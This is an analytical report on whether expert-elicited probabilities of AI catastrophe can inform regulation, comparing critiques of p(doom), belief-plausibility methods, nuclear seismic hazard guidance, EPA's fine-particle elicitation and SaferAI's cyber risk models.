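The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes from the Delphi study that, under most established risk frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be "intolerable" and trigger mandatory safeguards. But the study's notes describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies, and call 10% a reference level for comparing risks. Nuclear and aviation thresholds are designed for estimates closer to frequencies. A legal trigger at 10% could depend on how the researchers labelled a five-point scale.

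The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to justifying government policy with probabilities of AI-caused extinction or near-extinction. They accept forecasting in general, and in the preface to the essay's 2026 republication they mention that Narayanan advises LEAP.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the political premise that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that "experts think it's 10%" is not such a reason. Banning the open release of AI models, for example, would burden people who use them now. This premise seems right, but it doesn't rule out a number that comes with an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves praise the tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasons, and they want policymakers to ignore surveys that present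 only an aggregate figure.

They then go through three ways to support a probability. Induction relies on similar past events, as when an insurer sets a driver's premium using other drivers' accidents, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny probability, but it would apply to today's technology and not to the future systems that people fear.

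Deducing the probability of a catastrophe requires a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can calculate roughly how much dust would make harvests fail. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI developers, attackers and governments will behave.

That leaves subjective judgment as the basis for the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament's written rationales and found mostly speculation rather than quantitative models. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or lower, and another quarter put it at 12% or higher.

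Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is not enough reason to trust a forecaster who has no theory, because the record cannot reveal whether the forecaster overestimates very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. With a logarithmic score, which is better the more probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take around a hundred million questions to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse.

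That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions and that few of the questions concern rare events. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. If every question also concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions are enough. Overestimation of rare events can therefore be detected in principle. It is harder to find a thousand resolved questions about rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, similar cases are lacking. Success at predicting elections or AI test scores is only weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

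Their next premise is that estimates are probably too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes anyone who says 0% and turns out wrong, so an unsure forecaster does best to err high.

The selection argument is plausible, but the scoring argument is weaker. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the true chance is 1% or one in a million. Their overall probability is the average, about 0.5%, and reporting it gives them the best expected score. The average is close to the high end because the 1% case contributes nearly all of the risk, not because the scoring distorted it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out possible reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions,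 but that political position is not evidence about which way the estimates are wrong.

The last premise is that nearly any restriction would pass a cost-benefit test if governments used these numbers. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive equals about 80 million expected deaths, and counting future generations makes the loss almost unlimited. The restriction would pass even if the 1% was a guess that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

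### Replies from forecasters and decision analysis

Molly Hickman, a forecaster who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and then at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who leave out the numbers are still making a judgment about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and they recommend policies compatible with "a range" of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. One reader of the essay made a similar objection: if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions make it worse, and policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. These replies show that Narayanan and Kapoor are too confident in their policy advice, but not that any particular estimate is reliable.

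Hickman also defends forecasts of events with few precedents, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing contradictory headlines. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that a group can track evidence about an unusual event. But these forecasters got news of troop movements every week and learned the outcome within months, whereas forecasters of AI extinction have much less evidence to update on.

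A better argument for numbers is that they expose inconsistent beliefs, as a mistake in one of Hickman's own examples shows. Someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand means today's estimate should be at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Nobody could have spotted the problem if the person had said "extremely unlikely", "unlikely" and "more worried" instead.

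Decision analysts look for the probability at which the decision would change. Suppose a safety rule costs $2 billion and would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. It pays for itself if that chance is above 2%, because a tenth of 2% of $1 trillion is $2 billion. If credible estimates run from 0.3% to 10%, the government's decision depends on which estimate it believes. A rule with the same effect that costs $100 million pays for itself above 0.1%. Every estimate in the range is higher than that, so the government can adopt the rule without settling on one.

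This approach is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that work under many estimates, and it gives rough probabilities a modest use. It also requires a judgment about how much a given rule would reduce the risk, which p(doom), the informal name for someone's probability of an AI apocalypse, leaves out. In the example, the "tenth" matters as much as the probability, and none of the headline figures in the table include it. The difference between the MIT study's two scenarios comes closest, but the study's experts may each have imagined a different set of measures.

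### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) thinks that a single probability is the wrong format for this kind of ignorance. Imagine a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. At least one side has a star, so the *Belief* in rolling a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. At least two sides are blank, so the *Plausibility*, meaning how much the evidence does not rule out, is 4/6. Someone who guesses from the visible sides alone would give a probability of 1/3.

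For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. To get a probability, he ignores I and divides C by C + N. A probability of 25% can then come from very different states of knowledge:

- [0.25, 0.75, 0] gives 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 25%. The expert claims to know everything relevant, and Belief and Plausibility are both 25%.
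- [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003) = 25%. The expert has almost no evidence either way, so Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%.

If the estimate is [0.25, 0.75, 0], more research is pointless, and the government has to decide whether to tolerate a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. If it is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], research could change the estimate completely, so there is a good case for funding it and for choosing precautions that can be reversed later.

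Lohn applies the same idea to the 250-fold gap between the concerned and sceptical forecasters. Sceptics at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would have a probability of 0.1%, and concerned forecasters at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would have one of 25%, but both groups would have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. They would disagree only about the evidence for safety and how much they don't know. Lohn presents this as mathematically possible, not as what the forecasters thought. Their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ, but we can't tell by how much because nobody asked them for the extra numbers.

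The scheme also has serious weaknesses. When ignorance is this high, the probability depends on tiny numbers. If the expert at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] changes N from 0.003 to 0.009, the probability falls from 25% to 10%, and few people can reliably tell 0.3% certainty from 0.9%. The probability also depends on how the analyst converts the triplet. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, which is also reasonable, gives 49.9% for the original triplet. And if an expert has slight evidence for catastrophe and none against, say [0.01, 0, 0.99], Lohn's formula gives a probability of 100%.

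Combining experts brings back the problem of aggregation. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and the result depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%:

| Meaning of the rest, and rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

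In the top row, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, so their evidence for it combines to 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. In the other rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and contradict each other with weight 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, which gives catastrophe a weight of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Both rules assume independent evidence, though many AI experts have read the same papers. Lohn suggests a form of averaging for experts whose evidence overlaps, and admits that the variety of rules and results is an important shortcoming.

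Plausibility can also mislead people who see it alone. Complete ignorance about anything, including an alien invasion, gives a Plausibility of 100%, so a government can't use the measure to decide which threats deserve attention. A headline calling an AI apocalypse "99.7% plausible" would mislead readers more than most coverage of p(doom) does. Lohn himself expects that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large" numbers that motivate more aggressive policy.

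The useful part of his proposal is smaller and easier to adopt. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert could answer in words and cite the evidence. This would distinguish a well-supported estimate of 25% from a guess, without any new arithmetic.

### What a protocol could repair

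The faults in definition are the easiest to fix. In addition to its own questions, every panel could answer a shared one, such as how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Deaths and financial losses would have separate questions, and each question would state which policies the expert should assume. A panel that rates individual risks could also estimate the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe, which would have shown whether the MIT experts' overall estimate was closer to 20% or 85%.

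A pilot would catch some misread questions. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how a LEAP report presented experts' answers as the probability of rapid AI progress. The survey had asked what share of LEAP's panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. The two numbers can be very different. An expert might think there is a 30% chance of rapid progress, in which case 80% of the panel would choose "rapid", and a 70% chance of slower progress, in which case 5% would. The expert's single best guess for the share would then be 5%, although their probability of rapid progress is 30%. The LEAP team later corrected the report's wording. Asking a few experts to explain the question back before the survey would probably have revealed the confusion.

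Analysts can also test for format effects by asking half the panel for percentages and the other half for odds. The figure is usable for many purposes if the two sets of answers differ by a factor of two. But if they differ by a factor of a thousand, then before anyone writes the number into a rule, the analysts should report that the panel has no stable probability to give. Publishing every individual answer would let readers compute the mean and the median and see whether a few people's answers account for most of the estimated risk.

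A protocol can only partly correct for bias in how experts are selected. It can require analysts to recruit from each school of thought and to publish how they found the experts, how many declined and what the experts believed beforehand. But there is no neutral list of AI catastrophe experts to sample from, and whoever decides how many sceptics to invite also influences the median. Reporting each camp's estimates separately avoids that problem, and a government could then check whether a proposed measure makes sense on each camp's figures.

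No elicitation procedure can supply the missing evidence. The tournament already used private first estimates, months of discussion, incentives and written reasons, yet its groups' final estimates were still far apart. Formal studies of earthquake risk at nuclear plants have also produced different estimates, even though that field has far more data. When careful forecasters' estimates still differ 250-fold after they have heard each other's arguments, averaging the estimates mostly hides the disagreement. A regulator would learn more from an account of why the forecasters disagree, and from their probabilities for the nearer-term events on which the disagreement depends.

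## What did nuclear and environmental regulators require, and did it help?

The forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament followed a careful procedure and still disagreed. In the 1990s, by contrast, a committee on earthquake risk at American nuclear plants concluded that studies in its field often disagreed more because of how they had used experts than because of the science. The committee's advice became standard guidance, and the nuclear regulator has since built on it twice. EPA ran a large expert elicitation on deaths from air pollution but wrote only an advisory paper about the method.

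### Two studies of the same earthquakes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants in the United States. A plant must be able to shut down safely after an earthquake, so its designers need to know how strong the shaking at the site could be. NRC rules require them to investigate the geology and to use an appropriate analysis to address the uncertainty in their estimate. One example the rules give is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how likely the shaking is to exceed various levels in a given period. A result might be a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the ground accelerates at more than 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity.

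To calculate this, analysts need to know where the faults are, how fast they slip and how much energy seismic waves lose on their way to the site. These data are limited even in coastal California, where earthquakes are fairly frequent. Along much of the East Coast and in the Great Plains, large earthquakes are so rare that seismologists do not understand their sources well. Analysts there depend heavily on experts.

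In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, each completed a large study of earthquake hazard in the eastern United States. According to the NRC, the experts within each study differed significantly, and so did the two studies' average hazard estimates.

Suppose one study estimates the 1-in-10,000-year shaking at a site as 0.2 g and another estimates it as 0.4 g. A plant built for 0.3 g would be strong enough by the first estimate but too weak by the second, and the regulator would have no obvious way to choose between them. NRC's *Recommendations for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* (1997) confirms that disagreements among experts had led to disagreements about what shaking to design for.

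The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) wrote that report. Its seven members were funded by the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI, so both the regulator and the industry had a stake in the committee's success. The members summarised their advice in a journal article, *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), and explained what they thought had gone wrong in earlier studies, two of which they analysed in depth.

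Nobody was clearly responsible for the combined result. Experts did not meet in person enough. Sponsors had fixed in advance the rule for combining answers, so analysts could not adapt it when an answer turned out to rest on a misunderstanding. Some studies never made the experts' role clear, and experts might defend their own model at one moment and judge everyone's models the next. When someone gave an extreme answer, the discussion could turn to the person instead of the evidence.

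It is easy to see how each of these faults could change a result, but the committee inferred their importance from finished studies. It did not rerun an old study with the same experts and a better procedure, which would have separated the effect of the procedure from the effect of the science. The committee did try out its method for combining judgments in a workshop on ground shaking and found it very useful, but it was judging its own design.

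### A composite view of the field

The committee's main change was to what the experts were supposed to produce. It thought public policy needs the judgment of the whole informed scientific community, and a panel is only a sample of it. The analyst should therefore try to describe the range of views the community would hold if all its members studied the question in depth.

The committee asked experts to agree only on a distribution that represents the community's views, which is easier than agreeing on the science. Two seismologists may argue for years about whether a region can produce a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, but both may accept that about a third of their informed colleagues think it can. The committee considered agreement on the science almost impossible for some questions, and wanted participants to know that a lasting disagreement did not mean the process had failed.

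The approach also gives analysts a way to handle outliers. One past study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Mercalli scale, would strike throughout the Northeast. If the other four people on a five-person panel had given this no chance, equal weights would have produced a probability of 20%. Budnitz and colleagues suggest asking the panel how many seismologists hold such a view. If everyone, including the outlier, agrees that only one in a hundred does, the analyst can give the view a weight of 1%, which lowers the probability to 1%.

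One objection is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is right, as Morgan's distinction between surveys and elicitation suggests. A lone seismologist could have noticed something that the other 99 missed. The committee partly avoids this problem because it calls an expert with an unusual view an outlier only if they cannot support their interpretation with data or reasoning that the other experts find solid. An unusual view with good evidence should therefore keep more weight. Somebody still has to decide whether the evidence is good, and in an immature field the majority may be a poor judge of that.

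### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

The committee separated three roles so that experts would not mix them up. A proponent argues for a particular model, often their own. An evaluator considers all the models and data and says how much support each deserves. An integrator builds the composite distribution and takes responsibility for it.

The same person can play more than one role, but has to know which one they are playing. Say a seismologist has spent ten years on a model of how shaking weakens with distance. The facilitator might ask her to present it as a proponent and then return to being an evaluator, and she may then conclude that a rival model fits the eastern data better. As an evaluator, she first gives her own interpretation with its uncertainties, and then her view of what the informed community as a whole thinks.

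The integrator is usually a team of two or three people, because few individuals know the earth science, the hazard calculations and the methods of elicitation well enough. In the largest studies this team also runs the discussions. It interviews the experts individually before and after each workshop. In the workshops it encourages "active listening", in which people have to explain an argument back to the person who made it before anyone treats it as understood. It also tries to find out whether experts disagree about a hypothesis, a dataset, a parameter or the size of the uncertainty. Two experts whose final numbers differ tenfold may disagree only about one dataset.

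The committee's use of discussion seems to conflict with the advice to keep experts independent. But the committee reasoned that equal weights make sense only if the experts are equally informed and credible, and either independent of each other or about equally dependent. If three members of a five-person panel rely on the same catalogue of past earthquakes and the other two do not, a simple average counts that catalogue three times. Specialists in one field are never fully independent, so the committee tried to make them equally dependent by giving everyone the same data and exposing everyone to the same arguments.

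That is a sensible solution to the weighting problem, but it cannot remove an error that all the experts share. If the catalogue is wrong, five well-informed experts will now make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are right.

### Four levels of study

A full study of this kind is expensive, and not every site needs one. The committee therefore defined four levels, which rise in complexity and cost:

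| Level | Who makes the assessment | Where the range of views comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An integrator | The literature and the integrator's own experience |
| 2 | An integrator | The same, plus conversations with proponents and other specialists |
| 3 | An integrator | The same, plus workshops where those people debate |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators, led by an integrator who also facilitates | Each evaluator's own assessment, after workshops and interviews |

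At every level, a study must represent the diversity of informed views, explain the technical basis of each assessment, quantify the uncertainty, undergo peer review suited to its scope, and document all of this. A Level 1 study is cheaper because fewer people take part.

In the larger studies, a peer review panel follows the work as it proceeds and comments on the procedure as well as the science. Reviewers who see only the finished report can criticise the choice of experts or a badly worded question, but they can rarely get anyone to repeat the interviews.

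The National Research Council, whose panel reviewed the guidance, quotes the sponsors as saying that the future usefulness of seismic hazard analysis depends on doing it in a "meaningful and cost-effective way". But the most detailed advice was for sponsors with all the money and staff the study needed. A smaller organisation would have to rely on the lower levels of study, where the result depends more on one integrator's judgment.

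The National Research Council concluded that the committee had contributed substantially to the field. It also observed that the report dealt mainly with eliciting and combining opinions, and much less with calculating the hazard from them. The guidance could therefore improve the inputs to a hazard model without showing whether the model was right.

The committee did not get everything right the first time, and fifteen years later the NRC published a companion document, NUREG-2117, with practical instructions based on what analysts had learned from using the guidance. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2213), by Ake, Munson and colleagues, updated these instructions in 2018. Kevin Coppersmith, one of the co-authors, had served on the original committee. NRC staff also took part in a Level 2 study, published in 2021, of how to analyse a site's response to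 shaking.

According to Idaho National Laboratory, U.S. Energy Department facilities must review their assessments of natural hazards at least every ten years. The relevant standards, including NUREG-2117, agree in general terms on what to consider, but none gives a step-by-step method for deciding whether new information makes an old study obsolete. Geologists can usually wait for the next review because faults change very slowly.

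### Why EPA needed probabilities

EPA came to expert elicitation through cost-benefit analysis. Since 1993, a presidential order has required federal agencies to assess the effects of their major regulations, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, oversees these assessments and tells agencies how to do them.

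OMB's main instructions are in Circular A-4, which it issued in 2003. The circular requires agencies to carry out a formal quantitative assessment of uncertainty when a regulation's costs or benefits are expected to reach $1 billion a year. *On the value of formal assessment of uncertainty in regulatory analysis* (Jaffe and Stavins, 2007) describes this requirement as new. Agencies had rarely done such assessments before. OMB also told agencies that it could send back a rule if the analysis was inadequate.

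A common way to meet such a requirement is a Monte Carlo analysis. A computer picks a value for each uncertain input from that input's probability distribution, calculates the benefit of the rule, and repeats this thousands of times to show how the benefit could vary. Resources for the Future's *Not a Sure Thing* traced EPA's interest in the technique to the 1990s and predicted that the agency would use it more in response to A-4. If no study provides a distribution for an input, the agency can ask experts for one. It can also enter a single fixed value, but that makes the result look more certain than it is.

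The 2003 version of the circular is in force again. OMB completed a revision in November 2023, but in January 2025 the White House ordered OMB's director, in *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, argues in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the 2003 version is still useful, although he would have preferred to improve it.

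He also warned that agencies would need more analytical capacity and more help from OMB to follow the revised instructions consistently. He was referring to discount rates and the distribution of costs between rich and poor, but agencies face the same difficulty in analyzing uncertainty.

### Twelve experts on fine particles

EPA had received advice to use experts before the circular appeared. The agency used epidemiological studies to estimate deaths from fine particles (PM2.5), which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. In 2002, according to EPA, a National Academies panel questioned uncertainty ranges based only on the confidence intervals published in those studies. The panel suggested expert judgment as one way to include the uncertainties that such intervals leave out.

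A confidence interval reflects the chance variation in a sample. Suppose a study finds that cleaner air reduces deaths by 1%, with an interval from 0.5% to 1.5%. The interval does not account for doubt about whether air pollution causes the deaths, or whether the people in the study resemble the rest of the country. An expert who is 90% confident that the link is causal would leave a 10% chance of no effect, even though zero lies outside the interval.

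These doubts concerned large sums of money. *Expert Judgment Assessment of The Mortality Impact*, a journal article on EPA's study, reports that reductions in deaths made up as much as 90% of the monetised benefits in the agency's analyses of air rules. Suppose a rule costs $80 billion and improves the air for a population in which a million people die each year. If each avoided death is valued at $10 million, an expert who expects deaths to fall by 0.5% implies a benefit of $50 billion, and one who expects a fall of 1.5% implies $150 billion. The two experts would disagree about whether the rule is worth its cost.

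EPA's study took several years and examined how long-term exposure to particles relates to deaths in the United States. Analysts chose 12 leading experts nominated by their peers and interviewed each using a structured protocol. Each expert gave a probability distribution that reflected all the uncertainties they considered important. *Expert judgment on the mortality impact of ambient fine particulate matter* reports that the results suggested potentially larger central estimates of lives saved, and a wider range of uncertainty, than EPA usually used.

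The National Academies panel had reason to expect the wider range. The higher central estimates are more surprising, since experts who only added doubts about causation would have lowered them. These estimates suggest that EPA's usual figures may have been too low, but the experts were recruited through peer nomination, which is a reason for some caution. Peers tend to nominate well-known researchers, many of whom have built their careers on the link between particles and deaths. Hanea and colleagues also reported that peer recommendations are a poor guide to good judgment.

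Six outside reviewers, including Granger Morgan, examined the study. Mansfield and Patil (2006) summarised their comments in *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation*, a memo dated 29 September. The reviewers read a version from 25 August, and the final report is dated 21 September. Because the interviews were already over, the reviewers could suggest changes to the text but not to the interviews. A peer review panel under the SSHAC guidance is supposed to avoid this weakness.

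### What EPA did with the results

EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006) restricts the use of its findings to describing the uncertainty in analyses of benefits. EPA did not intend them for setting a limit on pollution.

The agency later used the experts' judgments to help answer the narrower question of whether there is a concentration below which particles cause no deaths. If there is, cleaning air that is already below it saves no lives. EPA's *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* (2010) presents the elicitation alongside a statement from the American Heart Association, comments from scientific advisers and two epidemiological papers, so readers could compare the experts' judgments with other evidence.

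The law also meant that even a perfect elicitation would have informed the debate about an EPA air rule more than it determined the rule. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the Clean Air Act directs EPA to regulate without weighing industry's costs against the monetised benefits to health. The agency does cost-benefit analyses because presidential orders require them, and those analyses are separate from the factors Congress told it to apply.

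In January 2026, EPA announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency said its past practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). It would still quantify emissions reductions while it considered alternative techniques.

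False precision is a real problem and was the reason for the elicitation, but the usual remedy is to publish a range. If a rule's benefits lie between $50 billion and $150 billion, a single figure of $100 billion is too precise, but omitting the figure gives readers even less information. Resources for the Future called EPA's arguments unsupported and objected that analyses would now count the costs to companies but not the benefits to health. EPA had spent years learning to describe uncertainty, and later cited uncertainty as a reason to publish no estimate. Advisory guidance on elicitation could not prevent this, because the agency was free to change the analysis that used the results.

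### Why the white paper stayed advisory

An EPA task force began writing about expert elicitation in April 2005, while the particle study was under way. In *Challenges for Policy Makers and Practitioners*, Hetes, an EPA scientist who discussed the subject with the task force, attributed the growing interest partly to demand for probabilistic assessments. The group had a draft by August 2006, according to EPA's *Expert Elicitation White Paper* addendum. Other agencies and a panel of the Science Advisory Board then reviewed the draft, and the final version came out in August 2011, more than six years after the work began.

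The EPA document was still only advice. It gives the opinions of the task force and states that it creates no legal rights and does not bind the public. A binding document would probably have been harder to agree on, because the companies that have to pay for cleaner air and the health groups that want them to pay would have had strong views on when EPA may use experts' probabilities.

EPA probably also had a good technical reason for restraint. It deals with questions as different as the toxicity of a chemical and the future cost of a technology, while the seismic committee wrote for one kind of calculation with a familiar set of inputs. A detailed rule that suits one of EPA's questions could be useless for another. EFSA, which also covers a wide range of hazards, responded with a handbook that includes the Delphi, Sheffield and Cooke methods.

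### Morgan's warnings about misuse

Three years after the white paper, Morgan published *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). He regards elicitation as a valuable addition to other evidence. But officials may be tempted to use it as a cheap substitute for research, which he warned against in a talk based partly on the article.

A panel of 12 experts costs less than a study that follows thousands of people for decades, and it produces an estimate sooner. An agency that gets used to relying on panels may stop paying for the research that experts need to make informed judgments. This problem didn't arise in the particle study because the experts had a large body of epidemiology and toxicology to interpret.

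Guidance can also encourage officials to consult experts on topics where nobody has predictive expertise, which Morgan cautions against. Once an agency has an approved procedure, an official can apply it to almost any question, and the result will include private estimates, written reasons and a peer review even if nobody knew the answer. Guidance therefore needs to include rules for when analysts should refuse to consult experts, and these are harder to write than instructions for an interview.

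Morgan prefers to show decision-makers the experts' separate answers, whereas the seismic committee wanted one composite distribution. The difference partly reflects the kind of decision being made. An engineer has to build the plant for one level of shaking, so somebody has to combine the views eventually, and the committee wanted a named integrator to do it openly. In an analysis of an air rule, EPA can show the benefits under each of 12 distributions and let readers see how many experts' estimates exceed the cost.

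### Did the guidance make estimates more accurate?

It is very hard to know whether the requirements helped with rare earthquakes. Suppose 60 plants each operate for 30 years, for a total of 1,800 plant-years. If analysts correctly estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance per plant per year of shaking above the design level, the expected number of such events is 0.18, and the chance of seeing none is 84%. If the true chance is ten times higher, the expected number is 1.8, and the chance of seeing none is still 17%. Even a tenfold error could therefore go unnoticed for 30 years. The calculation also treats the plants as independent, but one earthquake can shake several of them, so their actual record would be even weaker evidence of whether the estimate was right.

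Researchers can check parts of a seismic model sooner, for example by comparing its predictions for small earthquakes with instrument records. But a model that predicts small earthquakes well can still be wrong about the large ones that threaten a plant. EPA's particle study is hard to check for a different reason. Particle pollution causes deaths every year, but death certificates don't show which deaths it caused, so researchers have to infer the number of deaths from the same kind of studies that the experts had read.

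The case for the guidance therefore rests on other benefits, of which documentation has the strongest evidence. Under the SSHAC requirements, analysts must record the technical basis of each assessment, so a later team can see which assumptions to revisit when new data arrive. Earlier studies left it unclear who was responsible for the result, and naming an integrator fixes that almost by definition.

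Comparability probably improved too. Two teams that both try to describe the informed community's views are at least estimating the same thing, and their records should show where they diverge. But agreement between them would be only weak evidence of accuracy, since both may draw on the same specialists and papers.

There is also good evidence that the nuclear field has accepted the guidelines. Many studies have used them since 1997, and the NRC has kept publishing instructions for them. Licence applicants have a reason to use a procedure that the regulator helped to pay for, because the argument can then be about the geology instead of the method. This is valuable, but applicants would have the same incentive if the procedure were mediocre, so its popularity is weak evidence of quality.

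The record in environmental regulation is less encouraging. Opponents often challenge Clean Air Act rules in court, but the Act does not require EPA to weigh costs against monetised benefits, so a well-run elicitation gives the agency limited help in defending a rule. EPA's later leadership stopped publishing the dollar values of benefits despite the years of work on elicitation.

An AI regulator could reasonably hope for clearer records and more comparable estimates from similar guidance, but it would have much less basis for promising more accurate estimates. To learn whether accuracy improved, it would have to score experts on questions whose answers become known. Neither the seismic guidance nor the particle study relied on such scoring.

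### Which conditions carry over to AI?

Three features made expert elicitation workable in these cases. The experts estimated a bounded quantity, such as the shaking at one site or the change in deaths from a given change in exposure. Scientific theory connected the evidence to that quantity, through the physics of how waves lose energy as they travel or the toxicology of how particles could damage the body. And a regulator needed the answer for a decision or an official analysis. Some AI questions meet these conditions much better than others.

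| Condition | Chance of a catastrophe | Date a capability arrives | Parameter in a risk model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded quantity | Only with a defined harm, deadline and causal role for AI | Yes, if the definition includes a test and the effort testers make | Usually |
| Theory that links evidence to the answer | No | Weak: mostly past trends | Good for some technical steps, poor for human intentions |
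| Decision that needs the answer | Often unclear | Preparing for the next risk tier | Yes, if the model informs a release decision |

The chance of a catastrophe is the furthest from the older cases. Careful wording can make the quantity bounded, as LEAP's threshold of a tenth of humanity does, but it can't supply the theory. Seismologists who disagree about a fault can usually say what measurement would settle it, while the concerned and sceptical forecasters disagreed partly about whether to trust long chains of reasoning at all. An integrator could describe the range of informed opinion on AI catastrophe, but would have great trouble deciding who counts as informed. The seismic committee could leave that decision to a community that shared a body of knowledge and roughly agreed on who its experts were.

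Forecasts of when a capability will arrive meet more of the conditions. Forecasters can extrapolate from test results and records of computing power, and they will soon be able to check some of their forecasts, which seismologists cannot do for large earthquakes. But a trend is weaker support than a physical law because it may not continue. The arrival date also depends on developers' plans and funding, which have no counterpart in earthquake forecasting. The EU Code provides a use for these dates but does not say what a company must do if the range of estimates is wide.

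The parameters in a risk model are the nearest equivalent to what the seismic and particle experts estimated, but they differ greatly in how much evidence or theory experts can draw on. How often a novice's cell culture fails depends on biology and laboratory skill, and experiments can provide direct evidence about it. The number of groups that would attempt an attack in a given year depends on motives, for which terrorism specialists have no counterpart to the physics of seismic waves. Because a risk model multiplies such numbers together, if experts know the failure rate to within a factor of two but the number of attempts only to within a factor of a hundred, a Level 4 study of the failure rate will hardly narrow the final estimate. An analyst would do better to spend the money on studying the number of attempts.

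## Does elicitation work better on narrow AI questions?

Analysts can build a risk model, measure the steps that tests or past records cover, and ask experts only for the missing numbers, instead of asking them for the probability of an AI catastrophe. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has made one of the most detailed attempts to do this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which the team has applied mainly to cyberattacks.

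### From a scenario to a sum of money

The analysts first choose scenarios by combining lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, then keeping the combinations that are realistic, common in the past and likely to become easier with AI. For cyberattacks, SaferAI's team narrowed 560 combinations to nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

They then break each scenario into four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. An attacker may have to get into a network, move between machines and avoid detection before doing any harm, so the team divides the probability of success further, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics.

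Analysts next set a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They take most of the figures from records of past attacks, and a specialist reviews them. To test whether this review catches mistakes, the team sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the trial had only one reviewer.

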